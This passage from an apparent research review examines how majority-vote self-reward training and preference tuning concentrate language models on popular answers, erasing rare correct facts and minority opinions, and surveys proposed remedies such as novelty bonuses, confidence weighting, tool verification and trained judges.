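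Researchers could draw 1,000 answers to each of several thousand obscure questions and select the questions where the correct answer appears too often to be a stray guess but less often than one wrong answer. After training the model on votes, they would find which correct answers had disappeared, retrain the model on half of them, and test it on the other half. If the model recovered the untrained half much more often than it produced invented facts, voting had mostly made the knowledge harder to draw out. If not, researchers could teach the model the missing facts directly. Learning them faster than invented facts would suggest that some trace remained.

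Retraining is probably the most informative of these tests. It recovered most of the knowledge targeted by the unlearning methods that left a model's other abilities largely intact. A vote only makes another answer more likely, so a short training run is unlikely to remove facts more thoroughly than those methods did. This reasoning doesn't extend to a long run that ends in collapse, which can also damage the model's other abilities.

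## What preference tuning does to minority views

Concentrating on one answer is a loss in itself when the question is one of opinion rather than fact. If 60% of a population supports a new tax and 40% opposes it, a model that learns to always argue for the tax gains no accuracy and stops giving the minority view.

Much of the evidence about how training affects a model's opinions concerns *preference tuning*. Developers ask people which of two responses is better, then train the model to produce more responses like the ones people prefer. Like a majority vote, this makes popular responses more likely. But the preferences come from people, whereas a frequency-based self-reward favors the answers the model already gives most often.

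### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. By this standard, both supporting and opposing the tax are reasonable. Agreement among 64 samples from one model has no bearing on either test, because the samples are not the views of 64 different people.

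Sorensen and colleagues then define three ways for a model to represent more than one view:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers. Asked about the tax, it gives the case for and the case against. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. Asked to answer as an opponent of the tax would, it argues against the tax.
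- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It supports the tax in about 60% of its answers and opposes it in about 40%.

A model that presents both sides every time has Overton pluralism but not distributional pluralism.

Each kind also has drawbacks. Presenting every view can make a weak one look stronger than it is, and speaking for a group can reduce its members to a stereotype. Matching a population's opinions requires choosing a population and repeating its harmful opinions along with the rest. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) suggests a range of views for advice and policy debate, a single chosen view for personal assistants, and proportional sampling for creative work. A chatbot that answers a question about the tax with one randomly drawn opinion serves the user poorly,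 even if its answers overall match the population perfectly.

### How 60 to 40 becomes 98 to 2

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that the standard method of preference tuning greatly overrepresents the majority. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by fitting a reward model to the raters' choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

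P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If a share *p* of raters prefers A, the best-fitting rewards differ by

r_A − r_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For a 60 to 40 split, this is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The model then trains to earn a high average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. The optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of

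e^((r_A − r_B)/β) = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 57.7. If the model started out equally likely to give either response, it ends up giving A 98.3% of the time and B 1.7%.

Slocum and colleagues write the result as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · *p*^(1/β), where π_ref is the starting model and π is the trained one. Dividing the expression for A by the one for B gives the same odds. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative that trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

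| Raters who prefer A | Share of A after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, the starting model has limited influence. If it gives the minority's answer 90% of the time and β is 0.1, the trained model still gives the majority's answer 86.5% of the time.

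The calculation describes an optimum that a real training run may never reach. It also assumes that the 40% sincerely disagree. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used in some of their experiments, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of this may be random error. If so, magnifying the majority helps by filtering out mistakes, as a vote can on a factual question. But the formula gives careless errors and sincere disagreement the same weight.

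Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent training efforts keep only the majority's choice for each pair of responses and discard the rest as noise before training begins. A 51 to 49 split then looks the same as a 99 to 1 split, as it does under a majority-vote reward.

When there are more than two responses, the most popular one may not rank first. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, reward models rank responses by their *Borda score*, which is how often a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 45% of raters like an argument for the tax best, 40% prefer an argument against it, and 15% prefer a balanced answer. If everyone who favours a one-sided argument ranks the balanced answer second, and the other 15% split evenly over which argument to rank second, the balanced answer wins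 57.5% of its comparisons, compared with 49% for the argument in favour and 44% for the argument against.

Preference tuning would therefore favour an answer that only 15% of raters like best. If a model gave the three answers in those proportions, a vote among its samples would reward the argument for the tax, because a vote counts only how often each answer appears.

### Survey answers before and after tuning

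In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested how closely real models match public opinion. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls, then compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the answers of Americans overall and in 60 demographic groups.

Their score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible mismatch, and on a graded scale it penalises near misses less than distant ones. On a question with two options, a model that always gave the view of a 60% majority would score 0.6. A model can therefore score fairly well even if it has completely lost a minority view.

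Tuning on human feedback generally made the match worse. One tuned model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. The table compares it with davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text.

| Political group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
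| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model's opinions were closest to those of liberals, but it matched even liberals less well than davinci did. If tuning had only moved the model's opinions to the left, it should have matched them better. It didn't, probably because people within each group disagree with one another, and a model that is nearly certain of every answer can't reproduce that disagreement.

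Santurkar and colleagues also asked the models to answer as members of particular groups. This brought their answers only modestly closer to those groups' views and didn't fix any of the main failures, so the models were weak on steerable pluralism too.

Sorensen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with questions from an international survey. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. After tuning, the distance between the models' answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, and from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. For scale, the distance between the American and Japanese answers was 0.26.

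Sorensen and colleagues found that every tuned model they tested matched the survey answers of Americans, Japanese and Germans less closely than its base version did. The one exception in the study was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, and they could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models were the base and tuned versions of the same system.

All these models are several generations old. The tests also allowed them to choose only one option, so a model that would normally explain both sides could not do so.

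### Variety in open-ended answers

Researchers have also found less variety in free writing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, credit Kirk and colleagues (2023) with showing that RLHF makes a model's responses more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found very uniform output from tuned models of many families and sizes. If models from different companies also resemble one another, people can't find a missing view just by switching chatbots.

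Karouzos and colleagues then looked for which training stage causes the loss. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a copy from every stage. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example responses | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
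|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In both versions, most of the loss of variety came before preference tuning (here DPO), when the models learned to imitate example responses. Think lost more, probably because its examples came from just two other models, according to Karouzos and colleagues. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Researchers who compare only a base model with a finished chatbot, as in the survey studies, may therefore blame human preferences for a loss that imitation caused.

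Responses can differ in meaning without contradicting each other, so Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check pairs of responses for contradictions. On PRISM, Think's responses still tended to contradict one another, while Instruct's did not. But the researchers couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different viewpoints or just inconsistency.

On mathematics and coding tasks, researchers could distinguish the removal of wrong answers from a real loss of variety among correct ones. No one can make the same calculation for opinions, because there are no correct answers to check them against.

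Story writing shows why the comparisons used in preference tuning might not reveal the loss of minority views. An automated judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of different stories per prompt had fallen from about 6.9 to 2.6. A judge comparing two stories can't see that one model writes much the same story every time. Human raters comparing two answers about a tax likewise can't see whether a model always gives much the same answer.

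### One fuller answer in place of several

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) interpret this more favourably in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, arguing that a tuned model's answers resemble one another largely because each contains material that the base model would have spread over several answers, and because tuning removes irrelevant or useless responses.

They compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and on 50 open-ended questions from online forums. They drew five responses to each question. On the contentious questions, the overlap in vocabulary between responses rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after tuning, which would normally count as a loss of variety, but the responses were also about 11 times as long.

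GPT-4 then sorted the responses to the contentious questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side, whereas most of the chat model's responses presented both. By this measure, tuning reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether tuning had removed useful material. For the forum questions, they measured how much of each base response the chat model's answer covered and rated how helpful the base response was. Base responses with a lot of material missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful, and they found no sign that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints.

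The later results from Olmo 3 don't refute this account. Sixteen balanced essays on the same question would be very similar in meaning, so a measure of differences between responses would show a loss even if every essay covered both sides. Scoring can also miss balance. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model whether class divides people more than nationality does. The model explained why both matter, but the automated judge recorded the answer as "disagree".

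GPT-4 could also have made the opposite mistake, labelling as "both" an answer that mentions an opposing view in one clause and spends the rest of its length arguing against it. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on passages that each mix several opinions on a controversial topic, covering 100 topics in all. The models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints and misread passages that concede a point to the other side. Lake and colleagues' count of balanced answers may therefore be too high.

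Overton pluralism also requires more than covering two sides. Slocum and colleagues give the example of four possible answers to how best to reduce income inequality: a higher minimum wage, better access to education and training, a universal basic income, and lower taxes on the wealthy. A reply that weighs only the first two would seem balanced but leave out half the options. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the argument that ordinary tuning is compatible with Overton pluralism because long answers usually contain "a few varied perspectives". However, the least common views are the most likely to be missing from those few.

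Lake and colleagues don't dispute the survey results, which they say concern a different kind of diversity. A model could write balanced essays and still choose the same option whenever a survey forces it to pick one. Their explanation is plausible for the open-ended questions they studied, but they tested only small models in English. They also didn't ask whether a tuned model can still argue for one side when a user wants it to.

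### Asking for the other side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this directly. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural scales, such as individualism and collectivism. For each scale, they trained two copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one towards each end. They kept some questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

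When fine-tuned on the chosen answers, the models soon picked the trained side on nearly all the test questions, even those about work and family. This happened even when the original model had leaned the other way. The models were good at giving the opposite answer when instructed to at the start, but became worse at it with more training. RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer.

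A model might fail to argue for the other side because it refuses, or because it can no longer tell which answer belongs to that side. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described one end of a scale to the model and asked which of the two actions matched it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also picked the wrong action in this test. Refusal seemed to explain only a small share of the failures.

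Dierking and colleagues restored the ability with brief fine-tuning. They took the Llama-3.1 models whose scores on both tests had fallen almost to zero and trained them to match answers to viewpoints. Both scores rose above 90% on questions the models had not trained on, while the models' default answers mostly stayed on the trained side. This suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the other perspective rather than removed it. Short retraining similarly recovers supposedly unlearned facts. However, the matching and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other.

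Opposing views survived better in free writing than in multiple-choice answers. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with further training. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate how much is lost early in training.

These results limit the favourable interpretation but don't overturn it. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained every model towards one side, and they don't claim that commercial chatbots behave the same way. Lake and colleagues studied a chat model trained for many purposes. Such broad tuning may well produce fuller answers, even though one-sided training makes it harder to get the other view at all.

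### From raters' opinions to the model's own

None of these studies rewarded a model for giving its own most common opinion, so they are evidence about self-rewards only to the extent that preference tuning and self-reward training work alike.

Preference tuning and majority-vote rewards can both turn a small lead into near certainty. A vote does this more abruptly because it always gives the winner a reward of 1 and the rest 0. In the idealised formula, before GRPO rescales the rewards, that gap of 1 has the same effect as a 73 to 27 split among human raters. With β at 0.1, a vote won by 51 samples to 49 would multiply the winner's odds by about 22,000, whereas the same split among raters would multiply them by about 1.5.

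The direction of the change can also differ. Suppose again that 60% of people support the tax and that the raters are typical of the population. The table shows the results of the two formulas with β at 0.1, provided the vote draws enough samples for the model's most common answer to win.

| Model's support for the tax before training | After preference tuning | After one round of voting |
|---|---|---|
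| 10% | 86.5% | 0.0005% |
| 45% | 97.9% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 99.3% | 99.998% |

Preference tuning moves all three models towards the raters' majority, whereas voting moves each model towards the side it already favoured. Under voting, a bias that a model picked up from its training text could therefore grow, because there are no human raters to disagree with it. The table also overstates how well raters represent the public. If the raters lean one way, preference tuning will magnify that lean too.

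Dierking and colleagues' experiments are probably the closest match to a self-vote, because they too rewarded one side of every question. But they always rewarded the same end of the scale, whereas a model voting on its own answers might favour individualism on one question and collectivism on the next. If Wilson and colleagues' account of cancelling errors applies to opinions, the effects of these rewards could partly offset each other, and the damage would be worst where a model leans the same way on many related questions.

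If developers used multiple-choice questions to make opinions easy to count, a balanced answer couldn't win unless the options included something like "it depends". In that case, the fuller answers that Lake and colleagues found couldn't make up for the lost variety.

Most current self-reward training uses maths, not opinions, and the Olmo 3 results give some reason to think that this is less harmful. The RL-Zero models, which were trained directly from the base model, mostly on maths, code or instruction following, kept 93% of its variety on average. But their rewards came from outside checks, not self-votes. Training on self-votes can collapse a model until it answers "0" to everything, which leaves no opinions to measure. Milder losses of variety might also spread from maths to opinions, as they spread between maths problems in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*.

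Researchers could measure the effect on opinions by selecting survey questions on which a model's most common answer differs from the public's. They would train one copy of the model on its own votes on these questions, a second on its votes on maths questions, and a third on the preferences of a representative group of people. They would then compare each copy's answers with the survey results, ask it to argue for each side, and check which views appear in its open-ended replies. If the first copy lost the public's majority view and the third kept it, the cause would be the source of the votes, not preference training in general.

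## Ways to keep rare correct answers alive

Suppose a model gives the correct year for the bridge, 1913, in 30% of its samples, and a developer wants to train it on its own votes without losing that answer. The developer could limit how dominant any one answer becomes. This would keep 1913 among the model's samples in case someone later finds a way to identify it as correct. Making 1913 the model's main answer is harder, because the training then needs evidence that the year is 1913 rather than 1931.

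### A bonus for rare answers

The most direct way to preserve rare answers is to add a reward bonus that grows as an answer becomes rarer. A coefficient sets the bonus's strength, and Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how large the bonus must be. The bonus is a form of *exploration*, their term for anything in the reward or the training loss that keeps a model's probability spread over many answers.

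One analysis finds three regimes for a single question. With weak exploration, the model nearly always collapses onto one answer. With strong exploration, it keeps its probability spread over many answers. With intermediate exploration, either outcome is stable, and the starting distribution determines which one occurs.

The boundaries for the exploration coefficient are simplest when the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls the model towards giving all n answers equally often. The lower boundary is then 1/n and the upper is n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers. Between them, if the leading answer has a share M below one half and the other answers are tied, the model avoids collapse when the coefficient is above M(1 − M) · n/(n − 1). With ten answers, this threshold is 0.18 if the leader has 20% and 0.23 if it has 30%, so preventing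 collapse takes less exploration early on. The majority-vote reward needs more exploration, with boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77 for ten answers and 16 samples.

The bonus for rare answers equals −ln(share of the samples), multiplied by the coefficient. Suppose a model has almost collapsed, so that G − 1 of its G samples give the leading answer and one gives something else. The vote gives each leading sample a reward 1 higher than the lone sample's. Before multiplication, the bonus is ln G for the lone sample and ln(G/(G − 1)) for each of the others, a difference of ln(G − 1) in the lone sample's favour. The rare answer therefore becomes more likely only if the coefficient is above 1/ln(G − 1), which is about 0.37 for 16 samples and 0.24 for 64.

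This assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a nearly collapsed group of 16, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the division turns the vote's lead of 1 into a lead of 4.1. A bonus already in the reward grows by the same factor, so the threshold stays the same. A bonus added after the division has to overcome the lead of 4.1.

| Samples per question | Threshold if added before the division | Added after, answers still varied | Added after, nearly collapsed |
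|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

A KL penalty in GRPO's loss also bypasses the division, which may partly explain why it barely delayed collapse for He and colleagues. In the theory, raising the sampling temperature changes how fast a model collapses but not whether it does.

Hwang and Hwang tested the thresholds by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 MATH-500 problems, with eight samples per question. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems that started with varied answers ended with at least 95% of samples giving the same answer. A bonus of 0.6, just above the threshold, cut this share to 2% or less when they added it before the division, but the share was still 62–77% when they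 added it afterwards.

With the bonus in the right place, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71% of problems, compared with 56% after training on votes alone. But single-sample accuracy rose only from 35.4% before training to 36.5%, while training on votes alone raised it to 48.1%. The model kept its rare answers mostly by continuing to spread its probability across many answers, which limited its gain in single-sample accuracy.

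A separate model then picked the best of 32 new samples. Accuracy was 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the model trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. On these problems, a developer with a good way of choosing among samples would have done best not to train on votes. The chosen problems were unfavourable to voting, and the experiment used one small model, so the results could differ elsewhere.

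### Why variety can't overturn a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike can't change the order of their probabilities. If the answer 1931 starts out more probable than 1913, the two would have to be tied before 1913 could overtake it. But a rule that uses only the answers' frequencies would change the probabilities of two tied answers equally, so they would stay tied from then on. They would also have been tied at every earlier moment, which contradicts 1931 starting out more probable.

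The ten samples from the bridge example show that such a bonus is a poor guide to correctness. With a coefficient of 0.5, slightly above the threshold for ten samples, the reward is 1.35 for 1931, 0.60 for 1913 and 1.15 for each stray year. GRPO converts these to advantages of +0.81, −1.49 and +0.21. In this round, the correct year, 1913, gets a larger penalty than the −1 it got from the plain vote, while the two stray years gain. The bonus would start to help 1913 only after that answer had become much rarer.

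The proof treats each question separately and follows the average update. In real training, chance in sampling or updates on other questions can reverse the order, and Wilson and colleagues saw some wrong majorities become correct. But the bonus doesn't favour the correct answer, so a developer who wants to overturn a wrong majority needs another source of information.

### Three safeguards for contested questions

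Lin and colleagues built their remedy, TTRL-Guard, around the extinction window, the early period when a correct answer can still win some votes. It monitors the flip rate, which is how often the winning answer changes, and applies three safeguards:

- While the winner keeps changing, it gives the question less weight in training. The reduction is larger if one answer looks dominant despite recent changes.
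- During the same period, it gives a small reward to losing answers that have at least a quarter of the votes.
- If a question was once contested but one answer now dominates, it sometimes skips the update. It skips at most a quarter of the questions at each step.

The table gives average single-sample accuracy (%) on four maths benchmarks.

| Model | Plain vote | Reduced weight only | Minority reward only | Skipped updates only | All three |
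|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 44.6 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 58.6 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 59.7 |

Each safeguard helped every model, and the combination did best. For Llama on MATH-500, the combination also more than halved the share of questions that got worse. Even so, only 3 questions were Learned for every 100 that got worse, so well under 1% of all questions went from mostly wrong to mostly right. The safeguards protected existing correct answers but seldom made rare ones common. The questions that still got worse lost 75 points on average, up from 63, perhaps because the safeguards had prevented the milder declines.

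Requiring a quarter of the votes excludes the rarest answers. With 64 samples, an answer needs 16 votes. An answer with a probability of 20% gets that many in about one round in five, and an answer with a probability of 10% in about one round in 2,000. In the bridge example, even 1913, at 30%, might get no protection, because 1931 wins about 97% of 64-sample rounds and the flip rate would stay low. Lin and colleagues say that their method works best when a model starts with 30–70% accuracy, and that near zero there are too few correct minority answers to protect.

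Lowering the requirement would let in more wrong answers. *MS-TTRL* illustrates the risk on a set of causal puzzles. Accuracy was nearly 100% when it rewarded only the most frequent answer, but 19% when it rewarded the two most frequent. Both versions gave extra reward to rarer answers, which probably lowered the second version's accuracy further.

### Withholding the reward from a weak winner

A safer option may be to give no reward when the vote is close. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that GRPO gives each sample that matches the winning answer a larger advantage when fewer samples match it. If a share f of the samples match, each one gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is 1 when half the samples match and 2 when a fifth do.

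The SCRL method rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the second most common by more than 12.5 percentage points. It penalises answers with less than 12.5% of the samples, but only if the model was more uncertain than average when it gave them, so a rare answer that the model gives confidently is not penalised. A small additional term favours confident responses in general.

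This would help in some cases that matter for rare facts. If a correct answer has 20% of the samples and a popular mistake has 30%, SCRL doesn't reward the mistake. But it does nothing when a correct answer has 20% and sixteen wrong answers have 5% each, even though a plain vote would nearly always be right. It also doesn't protect 1913, because 1931 has enough support and a large enough lead to qualify.

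With 32 samples per vote, SCRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for the plain vote. But on the Minerva benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B scored lower with SCRL (29.5%) than with the plain vote (31.6%). Yan and colleagues report single-sample accuracy, so these scores don't show how many rare answers survived.

### Rewards for novel or confident responses

EVOL-RL, the method Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keeps the majority vote but ranks the responses on each side of it by originality. A response that matches the majority scores between 0.5 and 1, and any other valid response scores between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the responses whose reasoning least resembles the rest score highest. The method also rewards varied word choices and loosens the clipping that limits how fast a rare response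 can become more likely.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 with EVOL-RL improved its results on AIME 2025, which it hadn't trained on. The share of problems with a correct answer in 16 tries rose from 30.0% to 41.9%, while training with the plain vote left it at 29.9%. Single-sample accuracy rose from 5.5% to 16.1%, compared with 7.2% for the plain vote. EVOL-RL therefore avoided the loss of accuracy that Hwang and Hwang found, possibly because its novelty reward can never outweigh the vote. The problems also differed, since Hwang and Hwang deliberately included many whose majority answer was wrong.

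Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one sample was correct on MATH-500 questions where the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with the plain majority vote but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. This is the right thing to measure, although the percentages don't track a fixed set of questions, because which majorities are wrong changes during training.

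Novelty wasn't always the most important ingredient. With MATH-500 as the training set, removing it cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. With the 30 problems of AIME 2024 itself as the training set, removing novelty cut pass@16 from 40.9% to 35.6%, while removing the reward for varied word choices cut it to 31.4%.

Rewarding novelty would probably help less with an obscure fact. A response giving 1913 gets at most −0.5, however original it is, while any response giving 1931 gets at least 0.5. Short answers about a date also contain little reasoning, so there may be little originality to reward.

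*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses the model's confidence instead. Its method, DARE, divides each answer's votes by the average uncertainty of the responses that give it, then rewards each answer according to its adjusted share. If the 1913 responses were half as uncertain as the others, their three votes would count as six. The shares would then be 46% for 1913, 38% for 1931 and 8% for each stray. Because DARE uses confidence as well as frequency, it can overturn a majority that a simple bonus for rarity could not.

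DARE also adds a bonus for answers that the model gives rarely but confidently, and removes answers whose adjusted share is very low. With DARE, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 44.2% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 41.5% with the plain vote. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 50.6%, compared with 48.6%. On AIME 2024, the adjusted shares alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 7.7% to 16.6%, and adding the bonus and the removal step raised it to 19.8%.

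The method removes the least common answers, which is a serious weakness for long-tail knowledge because the correct answer may be among them. It also relies on the model being more confident when it is correct. Gemma-2-9B's preference for BMW as the maker of a Volvo bus shows that a model can confidently confuse the correct answer with a better-known one.

### Questions with several correct answers

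Some questions have more than one correct answer, and a developer may want the model to keep them all. *Inverse probability scaling* does this by dividing the reward for each correct answer by that answer's share of the samples. Suppose one correct answer makes up 60% of the samples and another makes up 10%. If every correct sample earns the same reward, the first answer gets six times as much in total. With scaling, both get the same total, since 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.1 / 0.1.

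The method requires knowing which answers are correct. Otherwise, it has the same problem as inverse propensity weighting, which left all four bridge dates tied. The version that *MS-TTRL* uses as a benchmark relies on labels.

The label-free method in *MS-TTRL* has the model check each of its distinct answers eight times. In each check, the model works backwards from the answer to what would follow if it were right, and compares this with the conditions in the question. The method accepts an answer that passes at least seven checks and rejects one that passes four or fewer. Answers that pass five or six stay undecided and get a reward equal to the share of checks they passed. Only accepted answers get extra reward for being rare. With 16 samples, an accepted answer that appeared once would get 2.5, and one that appeared eight times would get 1.1.

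On four tasks, this method found on average 19 percentage points more of the valid answers than the best label-free alternative. On the causal puzzles, accuracy fell from 94% to 60% when the method gave the extra reward without requiring answers to pass the checks first. On the maths task, however, the trained model found fewer of the valid answers than the untrained model did, though its 44% was still better than the 34% found after training on votes.

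The puzzles include all the information needed to check an answer, whereas a question about a bridge's opening year doesn't. A model that answers 1931 can repeat that answer in all eight checks, even if it's wrong. Self-checking therefore suits problems that are easier to verify than to solve, and most questions about isolated facts aren't.

### Checking answers with tools

A tool can supply evidence that the model lacks. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second language model turns each response into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the response's answer. A response that passes gets five votes instead of one. In the bridge example, three verified samples for 1913 would count as 15 votes and beat the five votes for 1931. A fully verified answer beats an unverified leader if it has more than a fifth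 as many samples.

The method beat the plain vote in all 15 combinations of model and maths benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 with the method and 15.8% with the plain vote. The second model judged responses correctly only 73% of the time. Giving extra weight to responses that passed the check worked better than discarding those that failed.

When the same 1.5-billion-parameter model checked its own responses, it reached 16.7%, so most of the gain came from the separate checker, a coding model that could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself. A checker evidently doesn't need to be good at finding answers if it can test them reliably.

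Liao and colleagues also tried logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Training on votes alone lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, but adding verification by a program that solves logical constraints raised it to 78.5%.

For facts, the equivalent tool would be a search engine or a database. Liao and colleagues mention retrieval as a possible extension but didn't test it. If a search for an obscure bridge found nothing, the vote would proceed as before. But the search might find pages about a famous bridge with a similar name and confirm the wrong year. The five votes for 1931 would then count as 25 against three, which could do more harm than not searching at all.

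### Rewards from documents

Fan and colleagues' CorVer uses Wikipedia counts instead of live searches. It penalises rare facts, but GRPO compares responses with one another, so a rare true fact can still be favoured over a false one. Suppose the correct date for a bridge is 1913, and Wikipedia mentions the two together once. A sentence giving that year scores −0.1, while a sentence giving 1931 scores −0.2 if Wikipedia never links that year to the bridge. However, a response that leaves out the date scores 0, which is higher than both.

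A single document could be enough to check an answer, whereas a model usually needs to see a fact many times to recall it reliably. Rewards based on documents could therefore be most useful for facts that someone has written down but a model can rarely recall.

If no document links the bridge to either year, both sentences score −0.2, so the reward doesn't favor either year. This could easily happen for a fact recorded only in a town archive, or in a table that the software can't read. If a developer does have a reliable document, letting the model read it when it answers may be simpler than training the model on it.

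### A judge trained on other questions

Shen and colleagues use known answers to some questions to correct the votes on others. Their method, TRUER, trains a separate judge on solutions to the questions with known answers, giving extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority ones. The judge then stays fixed while the main model trains on unlabelled questions. For each question, the judge checks the most frequent answer and, if it rejects that, the second most frequent. If neither passes, every response gets a reward of zero, so the question doesn't directly change the main model.

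Suppose 18 of 32 responses give the same wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. Under the plain vote, each correct response gets an advantage of −1.13. If the judge rejects the leading answer and accepts the second most common one, each correct response gets +1.48.

For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, a judge trained on 100 labelled questions raised the share of correct rewards from 76% to 96%. After training on these rewards, the model could solve 86% of the problems within 32 tries, compared with 67% after training on votes and 92% with gold rewards. Qwen3-1.7B could solve only 31 of the 40 AMC problems after training on votes, but 37 after training on corrected rewards, the same number as with gold rewards.

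The judge also makes mistakes. When Shen and colleagues reused the Llama judge on the AMC problems without retraining it, it withheld reward from 2,956 correct responses over the run, compared with 221 under voting. The model still solved more problems within 32 tries, 30 instead of 20. A correct answer in third place or lower would get no help, because it is never passed to the judge.

All these experiments used mathematics, where a judge can learn to spot faulty reasoning and apply the skill to new problems. But learning when 100 other bridges opened wouldn't help a judge determine when this one did. A judge with access to the main model's activations might do better, but when Gekhman and colleagues trained a classifier on activations and used it to choose among a model's samples, accuracy improved only slightly.

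### Labels from a different model

Yang and colleagues' method, Co-RL, trains two models on each other's votes without any labelled questions, so neither can directly reinforce its own mistakes. On MATH-500, this led to a much higher final score than training a model on its own votes.

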